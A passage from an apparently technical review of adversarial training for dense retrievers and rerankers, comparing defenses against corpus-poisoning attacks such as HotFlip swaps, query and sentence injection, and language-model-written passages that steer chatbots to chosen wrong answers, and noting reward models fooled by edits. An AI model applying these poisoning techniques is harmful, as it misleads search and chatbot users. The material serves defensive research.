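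Tamber and colleagues trained their retriever starting from E5, a model the size of BERT-base (110 million parameters) that had been contrastively pre-trained but not fine-tuned on retrieval datasets. For the reranker, they started from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and replaced its output layer with one that produces a score. They also used the same methods to train reward models, which score chatbot answers.

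Tamber and colleagues trained both rankers on MS MARCO, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and the fact-checking set FEVER, in versions that Thakur and colleagues had cleaned of mislabeled negatives. The loss uses only the seven negatives that come with each query, not other queries' passages. They held out 10% of the examples as a development set, and trained the retriever for up to two passes over the data and the reranker for one, in batches of 128.

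They tried each method at three strengths. For PGD the strength is $\varepsilon$, and for the other methods it is the penalty weight $w$:

| Method | Retriever: low, medium, high | Reranker: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary edits | $2^{14}$, $2^{16}$, $2^{18}$ | $2^{-4}$, $2^{1}$, $2^{6}$ |
| HotFlip swaps | $2^{7}$, $2^{9}$, $2^{11}$ | $2^{0}$, $2^{1}$, $2^{2}$ |
| Injection | $2^{8}$, $2^{10}$, $2^{12}$ | $2^{4}$, $2^{5}$, $2^{6}$ |
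| Paraphrases | $2^{10}$, $2^{11}$, $2^{12}$ | $2^{-5}$, $2^{-3}$, $2^{-1}$ |
| PGD ($\varepsilon$) | $2^{-10}$, $2^{-8}$, $2^{-6}$ | $2^{-11}$, $2^{-9}$, $2^{-7}$ |

The medium strength is meant to have the lowest contrastive loss on unedited development data. The low and high strengths should have slightly higher losses, but still lower than with no adversarial training. All the reranker's settings meet this rule. For the retriever, the high settings for rudimentary edits, injection and PGD had losses of 0.880 to 0.883, slightly above the 0.879 with no adversarial training.

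The strengths were chosen by development loss, which is measured without attacks, so the medium setting is best for clean ranking. A developer who cares more about poisoned passages might want a higher setting.

### Why the retriever's weights are so large

The retriever's penalty weight is $2^{16}$, or 65,536, while the reranker's is 2 for the same edits. Most of the difference probably comes from the scale of the scores. The retriever's score is a cosine, which can't exceed 1, and an edit that raises it by just 0.01 is already effective. The penalty squares that gain, which reduces it to 0.0001.

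The table shows the penalty for two such gains and how strongly the penalty pushes the edited passage's score down (the derivative, $2w$ times the gain). The calculations assume that the hinge uses the plain cosine and that the penalty is not averaged over passages.

| | $w = 1$ | $w = 2^9$ | $w = 2^{16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a gain of 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Penalty for a gain of 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.051 | 6.6 |
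| Push at a gain of 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 131 |
| Push at a gain of 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 | 1,311 |

The contrastive loss divides each cosine by the temperature of 0.01, which multiplies its gradient by 100. A negative that makes up 10% of the softmax denominator therefore gets a gradient of 10. With $w = 1$, the hinge's gradient would be 500 times smaller even at a gain of 0.01, and the hinge would have almost no effect on training. With $w = 2^9$, the two gradients are about equal.

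The same arithmetic may explain why rudimentary edits need a larger weight than HotFlip swaps. A random typo rarely raises a score by much, while HotFlip picks the replacement that should raise it most. Because the penalty squares the score gain, a weight 128 times as large gives the same penalty for a gain about one-eleventh the size.

The paper doesn't specify whether the hinge uses the plain cosine or the cosine divided by the temperature, but the weights strongly suggest the plain cosine. With the divided cosine, a gain of 0.001 would count as 0.1, and a weight of $2^{16}$ would turn it into a penalty of 655. That would overwhelm the contrastive loss, which is only about 0.88, yet the retriever trained with this weight had a slightly lower contrastive loss than the one without adversarial training.

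This reading only partly fits the reranker's weights. Tamber and colleagues mention a temperature only for retrievers, so a gap of 1 between two reranker scores should affect the loss as much as a gap of 0.01 between two cosines. Squaring that ratio of 100 gives a factor of 10,000, which would convert the reranker's medium weight of 2 for rudimentary edits into 20,000 for the retriever, roughly in line with the actual 65,536. The same conversion also gives 20,000 for HotFlip swaps, but the actual weight is 512. The two models presumably also differ in how much a typical edit raises their scores. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, a developer can't copy a weight from one model to another and has to search for it again whenever the score scale, the temperature or the kind of edit changes.

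### The combined recipe

Tamber and colleagues then trained both rankers on PGD, rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and injections together, at the medium strengths. They left out paraphrases, which had provided little protection on their own. PGD applies to every token in the batch. For each passage, they also pick one of the three kinds of edit at random, which saves the cost of making all three. Leaving aside the averaging over passages, the loss is

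$$L(x) + L(x+\delta) + 2\,w_t\,h_t$$

where $t$ is the kind of edit they drew, $w_t$ its medium weight, and $h_t$ its squared hinge. They double the weights because PGD adds a second contrastive loss to the first, which would otherwise halve the relative importance of the penalties.

The doubling doesn't make up for the random choice. If the three kinds of edit are equally likely and the penalty averages over the whole batch, each kind affects only a third of the passages and has about a third of the influence it had when Tamber and colleagues trained on it alone. The combined model could therefore resist a particular attack less well than a model trained only against that attack, even if the methods don't interfere with each other.

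### Keeping the whole vector in place

The hinge penalizes an edited passage's score gain only for the query paired with it in the training data. An attacker targeting many queries may find others for which the same edit raises the passage's score. For a dense retriever, the developer could instead limit how far an edit moves the passage's vector, which limits the gain for every query at once. If two unit vectors are a distance $d$ apart, their cosines with any query differ by at most $d$. For example, if the cosine between the original and edited passages is 0.995, $d$ is 0.1.

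Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, used a loss of this type on CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors in the same space. Their method, LEAF, retrains the text encoder $f_\theta$ to give an edited text $S'$ nearly the vector that the original encoder $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ gave the unedited text $S$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{S_i'} \big\| f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \big\|^2$$

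This formula uses no query, label or image. Because the target is the original encoder's output, the new text encoder still works with the rest of the system, and the image encoder doesn't need retraining.

The attack used during training changes one character. It tries a space at 50 random positions, one at a time, and keeps the position that moves the text's vector most. Then it tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the vector most. After training on 80,000 captions, CLIP classified 63.3% of news articles correctly when an attacker could change one character, up from 44.5%. When the attacker could change two, recall in searches across text and images was ten points higher on average than for ordinary CLIP models. Training on random single-character changes instead produced only about half the improvement in news classification.

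Abad Rocamora and colleagues had to restrict the edits, because changing one character can turn a word into a different word. Training a model to give "cat" and "car" the same vector removes the distinction between them. When they allowed such edits in training, the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Forbidding edits that create new English words avoided most of this drop. The hinge loss is less affected by these edits, because it does not penalize a fall in score when the meaning changes.

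LEAF's training target limits its use against corpus poisoning. The new encoder learns to imitate the old one on unedited text, including any passage that the old one already placed too close to the queries. The perturbations are also tiny compared with a HotFlip passage, in which an attacker may replace all 50 tokens. The retrained CLIP remained the most robust model in the comparison at up to five changed characters, but HotFlip can change far more text than that.

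## Testing against kinds of attack left out of training

Most of the defenses described so far, including PIAT, were tested only against the attack used to train them. Kumar and colleagues also tested their retriever this way and warn that it may not lower the ranking of passages built with gradients. A real attacker can pick any method, so a developer needs to know whether training against one attack also protects against others (robustness transfer).

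Tamber and colleagues ran the broadest test of this on rankers, attacking each model they trained in five ways. Training on edits gave some protection against other edits, and training on injected text protected against injected text, but neither helped much against the other kind of attack. Combining the methods worked fairly well against both, but an attacker with access to the model's weights could still push almost any irrelevant passage to first place.

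### The five attacks

The test uses the 97 queries of TREC DL 19 and DL 20, for which human assessors graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). For each query, Tamber and colleagues took three passages graded 0 and tried to edit each one until it ranked first, which makes 291 attempts per model and attack. The retriever ranks the edited passage against all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, while the reranker ranks it against only the untrained retriever's top 100.

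Three of the attacks edit the passage. Rudimentary edits and HotFlip swaps make the same kinds of change as the training methods of those names. Masked-model swaps hide a word and use ModernBERT, a separate language model, to generate replacements that fit the context. This method needs no gradients, and the result reads more naturally.

All three use the same search, which keeps 16 versions of the passage. At each step, it creates 16 variants of each version by making one more edit, scores all 256 variants, and keeps the best 16. It stops when a version ranks first or after 512 steps.

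The other two attacks insert text without any search. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a passage with a grade of 3 and succeeds if the score rises at all. The test makes 200 altered copies of each passage. In half of them the sentence is inserted unchanged at the start, middle or end, and in the other half a language model works it into the text. Query injection puts the query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the altered passage ranks first.

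None of the training methods used masked-model swaps. The combined model was trained on the other two kinds of edit and on injections, so these swaps are the only one of the five attacks left out of its training.

### Results for the retriever and the reranker

The tables give success rates in percent at medium training strength, with the average number of search steps in parentheses. The last column is the average nDCG@10 on 12 test collections, multiplied by 100. In the columns for edits, one percentage point equals about three passages.

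Retriever (E5, 110 million parameters):

| Training | Sentence injection | Query injection | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 31.2 | 4.31 | 99.7 (62.7) | 100 (16.2) | 100 (33.9) | 57.0 |
| Rudimentary edits | 29.5 | 3.48 | 94.8 (161) | 100 (20.3) | 100 (38.5) | 57.4 |
| HotFlip swaps | 30.2 | 3.74 | 99.7 (66.4) | 100 (18.4) | 100 (35.2) | 56.8 |
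| PGD | 28.2 | 3.99 | 98.6 (80.2) | 100 (17.4) | 100 (36.2) | 58.1 |
| Injection | 10.2 | 1.70 | 99.3 (63.8) | 100 (16.0) | 100 (33.9) | 57.0 |
| Paraphrases | 29.6 | 3.88 | 99.7 (62.0) | 100 (16.1) | 100 (34.1) | 57.3 |
| Combined | 10.4 | 1.28 | 93.5 (163) | 100 (24.2) | 100 (44.0) | 57.7 |

Reranker (Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters):

| Training | Sentence injection | Query injection | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | nDCG@10 |
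|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 21.1 | 3.08 | 94.2 (122) | 97.9 (61.8) | 93.8 (87.6) | 61.5 |
| Rudimentary edits | 23.0 | 3.05 | 75.6 (270) | 95.2 (106) | 90.7 (115) | 62.1 |
| HotFlip swaps | 21.8 | 2.96 | 85.2 (202) | 88.3 (178) | 91.4 (111) | 61.5 |
| PGD | 20.1 | 3.29 | 91.1 (168) | 97.6 (76.2) | 94.9 (90.9) | 62.2 |
| Injection | 0.20 | 0.03 | 96.2 (112) | 100 (52.4) | 95.9 (82.5) | 61.9 |
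| Paraphrases | 21.1 | 2.57 | 95.9 (114) | 98.3 (55.4) | 94.5 (87.5) | 62.3 |
| Combined | 0.32 | 0.03 | 80.8 (273) | 94.5 (151) | 92.4 (116) | 62.4 |

HotFlip attacks on the retriever succeeded every time, with or without adversarial training, but combined training raised the average number of steps they needed from 16.2 to 24.2. Tamber and colleagues argue that such success rates don't mean the training failed. They chose a large search budget to compare models by the number of edits an attack needs.

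### What an extra edit is worth

A failed attack counts as 512 steps in the average, because the search stops there. The averages therefore depend on how long the successful attacks took and how many attacks failed. After combined training, 56 of the 291 attacks with rudimentary edits failed against the reranker. The overall average was 273 steps, so the other 235 attacks must have taken about 216 steps on average. Without adversarial training, 17 failed and the rest took about 98 steps on average. With combined training, successful attacks thus took about twice as many steps, and about three times as many attacks failed.

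According to one caption in the paper, the averages cover only successful attacks, but this contradicts the main text. The main text is more plausible. At high strength, rudimentary training cut the success rate of rudimentary edits against the reranker to 30.2%, and the attacks averaged 450 steps. If that average excluded failed attacks, nearly all the successful ones would have come shortly before the step limit.

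Separating successful attacks from failed ones also helps explain a case where combined training did worse than training on a single method. HotFlip needed an average of 178 steps against the reranker trained only on HotFlip swaps and 151 against the combined one. Successful attacks took about the same number of steps against both, roughly 134 and 130. Most of the difference comes from the failed attacks, of which there were 34 against the HotFlip-trained reranker and 16 against the combined one.

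How much a defender gains from a higher average number of attack steps depends on the attacker. An attacker who has the retriever's weights scores 256 candidates per step, so going from 16.2 steps to 24.2 means running the retriever about 6,200 times instead of 4,100, which is a trivial amount of extra computation. The slowest attack in the study, HotFlip against 3-billion-parameter reward models, took about a day on one GPU for 300 texts, or about five minutes each, and the retriever is less than a twentieth the size of those models.

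Extra steps are a bigger obstacle for an attacker who has to submit each candidate to somebody else's system to get its score. Combined training raised the number of candidates that rudimentary edits took against the retriever from about 16,000 to 42,000, and an operator might notice or block that many submissions. But this attacker could switch to masked-model swaps, which also need only scores and took about 11,000 candidates against the same retriever.

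More edits also damage a passage more visibly, which might help a filter or a reader catch it. Masked-model swaps are again the exception. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about trees rises to first place for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic. The version made with 40 HotFlip swaps contains strings like "rhythmwave tosit". The version made with 113 masked-model swaps consists mostly of readable but odd text, such as "rats rapidly begin craving coffee".

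### Protection against one kind of edit partly carries over to others

Rudimentary training, which uses random typos and word swaps, transferred best to attacks left out of training. HotFlip needed 20.3 steps against the retriever trained this way and 18.4 against the one trained on HotFlip. The order was the same at low and high strength. On this evidence, a developer with a dense retriever could leave out HotFlip training and lose little. For the reranker, HotFlip training was clearly better against HotFlip, which needed 178 steps compared with 106.

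Tamber and colleagues also checked whether stronger training gives more protection. For each query, they computed the rank correlation between training strength and robustness, which is 1 if stronger training always helps and 0 if there is no trend. For the retriever, the strength of rudimentary training correlated at 0.87 with robustness to HotFlip and 0.68 with robustness to masked-model swaps. A high correlation can still come with a small effect, since even at high strength, masked-model swaps needed only 46.2 steps, compared with 33.9 without adversarial training.

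Although PGD makes only tiny shifts, training with it helped somewhat against rudimentary edits, which needed 80.2 steps instead of 62.7 against the retriever and 168 instead of 122 against the reranker. HotFlip needed only about one more step against the retriever at medium strength, and between five and six more at high strength.

Masked-model swaps give the best estimate of how well combined training works against a new kind of edit. After combined training, attacks using these swaps needed about 30% more steps against the retriever and 32% more against the reranker, but still succeeded at least 92% of the time against both. Attacks using rudimentary edits, which the combined models had trained on, needed more than twice as many steps as before. In a separate test with a single edit, masked-model swaps still often raised the score after combined training. Tamber and colleagues point out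 that some of those swaps may be harmless rewordings, for which a slightly higher score is not a mistake.

### Edits and injections need separate training

Training on edits gave almost no protection against inserted sentences. The retriever's failure rate fell from 31.2% to 29.5% with rudimentary training and to 30.2% with HotFlip training. The reranker's failure rate rose slightly with both, and low-strength rudimentary training raised it to 28.9%.

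Injection training left the retriever about as easy to attack with edits as before, and at all three strengths it made the reranker slightly easier to attack. HotFlip, for example, needed 48 to 52 steps on average, down from 61.8.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of attack produce very different texts. An edited passage gains its score from dozens of small changes that each make the text less normal, while an inserted sentence is ordinary prose in the wrong place. A model can therefore learn to resist one kind without learning to resist the other. But training on one kind can sometimes help against both. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on injections, rudimentary edits needed 163 steps instead of 97.9, and the other two kinds of edit needed about 50% more steps.

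Paraphrase training hardly helped against any attack. The retriever's step counts barely changed, and the reranker's fell slightly for rudimentary edits and HotFlip. Average nDCG@10 rose by 0.3 points for the retriever and 0.8 for the reranker. The paraphrases are fluent and keep the passage's meaning, while the attacks turn an irrelevant passage into something that resembles an answer, so the training examples probably never resembled what the attacks produce. Paraphrase training did help the retriever when an attacker could make only one rudimentary edit or one HotFlip swap, but not against a long search.

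### A lower score can still mean a high rank

With the combined reranker, only 0.32% of inserted sentences raised a passage's score. But this test can miss harmful attacks because it counts an attack as successful only if the score rises. An attacker could copy a passage that answers the question, insert an advertisement, and add the copy to the collection. If the copy scores slightly below the original, the test counts the attack as a failure, although the copy may rank second and most users will see the advertisement.

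*Illusions of Relevance* shows how large this difference can be. When the study added an unrelated sentence to the end of a relevant passage, four rerankers without adversarial training ranked the altered passage first only 1% to 17% of the time but in the top five 88% to 97% of the time. The hinge penalty only pushes the altered passage below the original, not further down, and Tamber and colleagues don't report where the altered passages ranked after training.

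The query injection test is also mild, because it inserts the query only once. In *Illusions of Relevance*, repeating the query three times at the start of a random passage raised the share of passages that ranked first from 0.4% to 17.5% for the retriever BGE-base, and from 7.6% to 29.3% for the reranker MonoT5-base. The reranker's failure rate in the injection test fell impressively, from 3.08% to 0.03%, but this is weak evidence that the reranker would resist repeated queries, a stronger attack that is just as easy to carry out.

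### Why the reranker gained more

Combined training cut the success rate of sentence injection by two thirds for the retriever and by 98% for the reranker. HotFlip needed 1.5 times as many steps as before against the retriever and 2.4 times as many against the reranker. But the two models improved about equally against masked-model swaps, and the retriever improved slightly more against rudimentary edits.

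Tamber and colleagues don't test why the results differ, so any explanation is conjecture. The most obvious one is that the reranker processes the query and passage together, so it can detect whether an inserted sentence is related to the query. The retriever encodes the passage as a vector without the query. It averages the network's outputs for all the tokens, so an inserted sentence always moves the vector a little, and some queries will happen to lie in that direction.

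The reranker also started from a much newer language model, more than five times as large as the retriever's. Li and colleagues found that the advantage of retrievers built on large language models depends on the kind of change. Misspelling one word in MS MARCO queries lowered nDCG@10 by about 42% for Contriever and 17% for BGE-M3, but by 6% to 12% for the three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered it by 22% to 27% for all the models. These tests changed queries instead of passages, but they suggest that a newer base model could help against some attacks and not others.

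Model size alone doesn't explain robustness well. Tamber and colleagues attacked three reward models from one family that had apparently had no adversarial training. The model with 3 billion parameters was harder to beat with edits than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

Part of the gap between the retriever and the reranker may come from training strength. Tamber and colleagues set the penalty weights by the loss on ordinary data, so "medium" strength could protect one model more than the other. With the highest weight for injection training, the retriever's failure rate on inserted sentences fell to 4.48%, less than half the rate at medium strength but still far above the reranker's.

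The closest thing to a controlled comparison is in *VerTox*, which trained small language models to write fluent passages that stay on topic but change the facts. Its targets included RepLLaMA, a dense retriever, and RankLLaMA, a reranker, both built on the language model LLaMA. The strongest of the three generators got the false passage ranked first for an average of 84% of queries with RepLLaMA and 68% with RankLLaMA. The figure for BGE-base, a much smaller retriever, was 82%, so reading the query and passage together, as RankLLaMA does, seems to have mattered more than the size of the base model. However, the generators were trained against a dense retriever, which may have made them better at fooling other dense retrievers, and the study didn't test any defenses.

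A developer could settle much of this by training Qwen3-0.6B as a dense retriever with the combined recipe and comparing it with the reranker.

### Ordinary search

Combined training slightly improved ordinary search. Average nDCG@10 rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. Nearly half of the retriever's gain comes from one collection, CLIMATE-FEVER, where its score rose from 31.3 to 35.4. The retriever lost between 0.2 and 1.0 points on four of the 12 collections, and the reranker lost 0.5 and 1.2 points on two.

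PGD probably accounts for much of the combined retriever's result, since the retriever trained with PGD alone had a higher average, 58.1. At the highest PGD setting, the retriever still averaged 57.3, but this average hides a serious drop in nDCG@10 on Natural Questions, from 51.6 to 42.5. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

### One passage for many unseen queries

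The five attacks don't include several important ones. Tamber and colleagues didn't run the synonym attack that PIAT defends against, so the two methods can't be compared on a common test. They also didn't test fluent false passages like those from *VerTox*.

The biggest omission is the corpus poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues, in which the attacker tries to get a few passages into the top results for many queries they have never seen. In all the tests by Tamber and colleagues, the attacker targets one known query at a time. Li and colleagues measured attacks on unseen queries, but on published retrievers that they had not adversarially trained. Nobody seems to have checked whether adversarial training like that of Tamber and colleagues makes this attack harder.

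The results for known queries don't show whether adversarial training helps against attacks on unseen queries. Attacking a known query is so easy that the success rate against the retriever stays at 100% even when the model has improved. A passage aimed at unseen queries has to score well for a cluster of them at once, and it usually failed against most of the retrievers that Li and colleagues attacked. A small gain in robustness might therefore stop many of the attacks that still succeed.

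It is also possible that training would hardly help, since the hinge covers only the one query paired with each passage in training.

The experiment would take little compute. Tamber and colleagues have published their code and models, and the faster version of HotFlip makes a passage in about 15 minutes. One GPU could therefore produce 50 passages against the untrained retriever in half a day, and 50 against the combined one in another half day.

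## Testing against stronger optimizers and larger search budgets

An attack on a trained model can fail because the model has improved or because the attacker stopped searching too early. A comparison by Tamber and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They attacked two retrievers, one without adversarial training and one trained on rudimentary edits at the highest strength. Both attacks used rudimentary edits, which the trained retriever should resist best, and were run with a small search budget and then a large one. The table gives the share of irrelevant passages that reached first place.

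| Search budget | Most candidates tried per passage | No adversarial training | Trained on rudimentary edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 8 versions kept, 8 variants of each | 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 512 steps, 16 versions kept, 16 variants of each | 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Training seems to prevent 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with the small budget, but only 22% with the large one. Of 291 attacks on the trained retriever, 27 succeeded with the small budget and 227 with the large one. The attacker tried at most 16 times as many candidates with the large budget, and one GPU can run that many through a retriever of this size in minutes.

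The budget matters so much because training mostly slowed the attack down. In the larger search, successful attacks took an average of about 61 steps against the untrained retriever and about 193 against the trained one. A limit of 128 steps therefore gives most attacks on the untrained retriever enough time to succeed but stops most attacks on the trained one too early. With a limit of five steps, nearly all attacks on both models would probably have failed, and training would have seemed to make no difference.

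Even 78% may be too low an estimate of the risk, because the other 64 attacks ended only when they reached step 512, and some might have succeeded with more steps.

### Why the protection runs out

The training compares each passage only with copies that are one edit away. A 50-token passage has about 1.5 million variants that differ in one token and about a trillion that differ in two. An attack that makes 40 swaps produces text very different from the training examples.

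Suppose an irrelevant passage has a cosine of 0.60 with the query and needs 0.80 to rank first. Before training, one good swap raises it to 0.61, a second to 0.62, and so on. After training, no single swap raises it above 0.60, so the hinge penalty is zero. But a copy with three swaps may still score 0.63, and one with 30 swaps may score 0.80, because training never penalized either of them.

A search that accepts only improvements would stop at the first step. HotFlip, as usually run against retrievers, has this weakness. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) point out in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that it leaves the passage unchanged when none of its candidates helps, and can then test the same swaps repeatedly. The search that Tamber and colleagues use can cross a flat region because it keeps 16 versions at each step, at most eight of them from the previous step.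 At least eight therefore contain a new edit, even if that edit lowered the score.

Paraphrase training showed that resistance to a single edit doesn't guarantee resistance to a long search. Training on rudimentary edits made the attack take three times as long. If it had only made the first edit harder, the attack would have lost just a few steps, so the protection evidently carries over to passages with many edits, though it weakens as edits accumulate. Tamber and colleagues don't test why it weakens, so the explanation above is only a plausible mechanism.

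### Optimizers that search better than HotFlip

A better search method can strengthen an attack without a larger budget. Su and colleagues' attack, AGGD, modifies how HotFlip chooses swaps. Instead of picking a token position at random, it uses the gradient to compare the estimated effects of swaps across all positions, and it tries the next-best candidates when the top ones fail. Both attacks run the network on the same number of candidates per step. In a test on Contriever, AGGD's candidates included the best available swap more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

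The table shows the percentage of unseen queries for which one poisoned passage of 30 tokens reached the top 20. Each cell gives the Natural Questions figure before the slash and the MS MARCO figure after it. The random attack tries swaps without using gradients.

| Retriever | Random | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2 / 66.9 | 91.1 / 83.7 | 92.5 / 85.5 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 32.5 / 14.0 | 58.4 / 22.7 | 63.5 / 24.4 |
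| ANCE | 31.0 / 49.4 | 65.7 / 76.2 | 80.9 / 93.6 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 3.7 / 6.4 | 5.4 / 9.9 | 6.9 / 12.8 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 1.7 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 5.8 | 2.2 / 5.2 |

AGGD gained 15 and 17 points over HotFlip on ANCE and little elsewhere. Most of the smaller differences could be chance, since the standard deviation over four runs reached 17 points for the fine-tuned Contriever. HotFlip did better in some tests on other collections. When passages built on Natural Questions were inserted into a collection for financial questions, HotFlip's reached Contriever's top 20 for 69.7% of queries, compared with 64.9% for AGGD's. A developer who tests with only one of these attacks will sometimes use the weaker one.

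The rates are high partly because the poisoned passage competed with only 10,000 others. When Zhong and colleagues attacked ANCE with one HotFlip passage in a corpus of 2.7 million, the passage reached the top 20 for 1.0% of queries.

GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimizer, differs from HotFlip in that it changes several tokens per round, averages its gradients over slightly altered copies of the passage, and discards token sequences that change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. Removing any one of these features lowered attack success by 5% to 16%. GASLITE's advantage over HotFlip depends on the retriever. When the attacker knew the query, GASLITE always succeeded on all nine models. HotFlip did the same on four of them, but its success rate was only 35% on E5 and 27% on GTR-T5.

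E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM to GASLITE's attacks on whole topics, even though it looks much safer when tested only with HotFlip, which never failed against MiniLM. These are different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that testing with a weak attack can rank models in the wrong order as well as make them all look too safe. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses attack success to choose between training recipes.

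### Attacks that write fluent text

Several attacks from 2026 use language models to write or revise the poisoned passage. *VerTox* trains a small language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on a retriever's scores. On SimLM, the retriever used in training, its best generator got a false passage ranked first for 84% of queries on web passages and 80% on other subjects, compared with 2% and 8% for HotFlip. Prompting a larger language model without this training achieved 54% and 49%, so the reinforcement learning added about 30 points.

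The gap to HotFlip probably reflects that particular HotFlip attack as much as the method. That attack succeeded 2% of the time, while on the same web queries Tamber and colleagues' HotFlip search moved irrelevant passages to first place 100% of the time against E5, a retriever of the same size as SimLM.

The generator takes less than a second per passage, while HotFlip takes about eight minutes, so limiting search steps hardly constrains the generator. Most of the attacker's effort goes into training it. Developers who test a hardened ranker this way should therefore retrain the generator with that ranker's scores as the reward.

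*RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) has a language model write a passage that leads a chatbot to a chosen wrong answer, then swaps in other words that fit the context, keeping the swaps that a retriever scores highest. On Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever and five poisoned passages per question, the chatbot gave the chosen answer 90% of the time. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that uses HotFlip, achieved 59%. RefineRAG's passages filled 89% of the top five places and PoisonedRAG's filled 95%, so the gain came from misleading the chatbot rather than from ranking higher. The word swaps did improve RefineRAG's ranking, since its passages filled only 73% of the top five places without them.

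More searching did not always help this attack. On MS MARCO, going from 10 to 15 rounds of swaps raised the share of poisoned passages in the top five from 70% to 74%, but the rate of wrong answers fell from 83% to 81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that further swaps weaken the false message. The drop is small, but it means the largest search budget need not be the worst case when success depends on the chatbot's answer.

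*SilentRetrieval* also combines a search over words with a language model that adds the false claim at the end. One poisoned passage per query reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries on a reduced version of Natural Questions and 81.3% on MS MARCO. The paper describes this as the strongest retrieval result in its comparison, which included GASLITE and the HotFlip attack of Zhong and colleagues.

The attack starts from the passage that already ranks first for the query, shortened or lengthened to about 100 tokens. The search only has to keep this passage near the top after the false claim is added. The hinge penalty doesn't address this, because the altered copy can succeed while scoring below the original.

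*Led to Mislead* trains a language model to write sentences that raise a document's rank when inserted into it. The training examples come from earlier insertions and the rank changes they produced, so the attacker needs only the target's search results. The paper reports that the method achieves significantly higher promotion rates than earlier attacks and carries over to retrievers, rerankers and rankers built on large language models.

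### No results yet on hardened rankers

None of these six attacks appears to have a published result against a retriever or reranker hardened by adversarial training. Su and colleagues attacked five standard retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine, plus three newer ones, and tested filters as defenses. *VerTox* states that it did not evaluate adversarial retraining. RefineRAG's targets were Contriever, its fine-tuned version and ANCE. *SilentRetrieval* tested reranking, a combination of retrieval methods, and having the language model read each passage separately. *Led to Mislead* describes its targets by architecture and doesn't mention hardening.

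The stronger attacks have not been tested against adversarially trained models, and their success rates on ordinary models can't replace those tests. Adversarial training might stop some of these attacks and have no effect on others, and it might also change how much they outperform HotFlip.

Testing with stronger optimizers and larger search budgets would be most informative for hardened rerankers, which still resisted some HotFlip attacks, and for attacks on unseen queries. HotFlip already defeats the hardened retrievers every time when the attacker knows the query.

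### When the gradient misleads the attacker

HotFlip can also fail because training has made the gradient a poor guide to texts that would fool the model, even though such texts still exist. Security researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose 300 of the 30,000 possible tokens at some position would raise a passage's score. An attacker who tests 100 tokens at random has a 63% chance of trying at least one of the 300. HotFlip tests the 100 tokens that the gradient ranks highest. If all 300 useful tokens rank below the top 100, HotFlip tries none of them and leaves the passage unchanged. The tester records a failed attack, though a random search would probably have found an improvement.

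Training with one-step attacks can encourage gradient masking. The network can weaken a gradient-guided attack by no longer giving bad text high scores, or by changing its scores so that the gradient points to useless swaps. The loss on the training attacks looks equally good in both cases.

Gradients predict the effects of token swaps only roughly, even in models without adversarial training. When Su and colleagues compared these predictions with the swaps' true effects, the swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, and the best swap was in the top ten 58% of the time. A developer could make the same comparison before and after adversarial training. If the predictions had become much less accurate, a drop in HotFlip's success would be weak evidence of robustness.

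Another warning sign is a gradient-based attack that does worse than a gradient-free one with the same budget, since it has more information and should usually do at least as well. Ben-Tov and Sharif found this in retrievers that had no adversarial training. Filling the end of a passage with the query beat HotFlip on three of their nine retrievers, for example by 59% to 35% on E5. The main cause was HotFlip's unstable token sequences, not its gradients, but a tester who relied on HotFlip alone would still have overestimated those three retrievers' robustness.

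The best available evidence on adversarially trained models comes from the strongest HotFlip training that Tamber and colleagues tried. The table gives success rates in percent, with average steps in parentheses. Only HotFlip uses the target's gradients. An attack on a reward model succeeds if a rejected chatbot answer outscores the preferred one.

| Model | HotFlip | Rudimentary edits | Masked-model swaps |
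|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, untrained | 100 (16.2) | 99.7 (62.7) | 100 (33.9) |
| Retriever, HotFlip training | 100 (21.8) | 99.0 (75.9) | 99.7 (38.8) |
| Reranker, untrained | 97.9 (61.8) | 94.2 (122) | 93.8 (87.6) |
| Reranker, HotFlip training | 89.0 (188) | 85.2 (204) | 92.8 (107) |
| Reward model, untrained | 95.3 (93.8) | 93.3 (97.9) | 99.3 (48.6) |
| Reward model, HotFlip training | 42.0 (382) | 30.3 (403) | 89.7 (140) |

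HotFlip was still the fastest of the three attacks against the retriever after training, so the retriever's gradients were clearly still useful. Against the reranker, HotFlip was the fastest attack before training but much slower than masked-model swaps afterward. The attacks differed most on the reward model. Testing it only with HotFlip would show success falling from 95% to 42%, although masked-model swaps still worked 90% of the time.

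Gradient masking may explain part of this result, but probably not all of it. Rudimentary edits don't depend on gradients either, and their success against the reward model fell even further than HotFlip's. Much of the improvement must therefore be real. Masked-model swaps may have kept working because they produce natural words in plausible places, while HotFlip training makes the model more robust to strange ones. Both explanations support testing with attacks that produce readable text and don't rely on the target's gradients.

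### A test procedure

These results suggest a procedure for testing a retriever or reranker after adversarial training:

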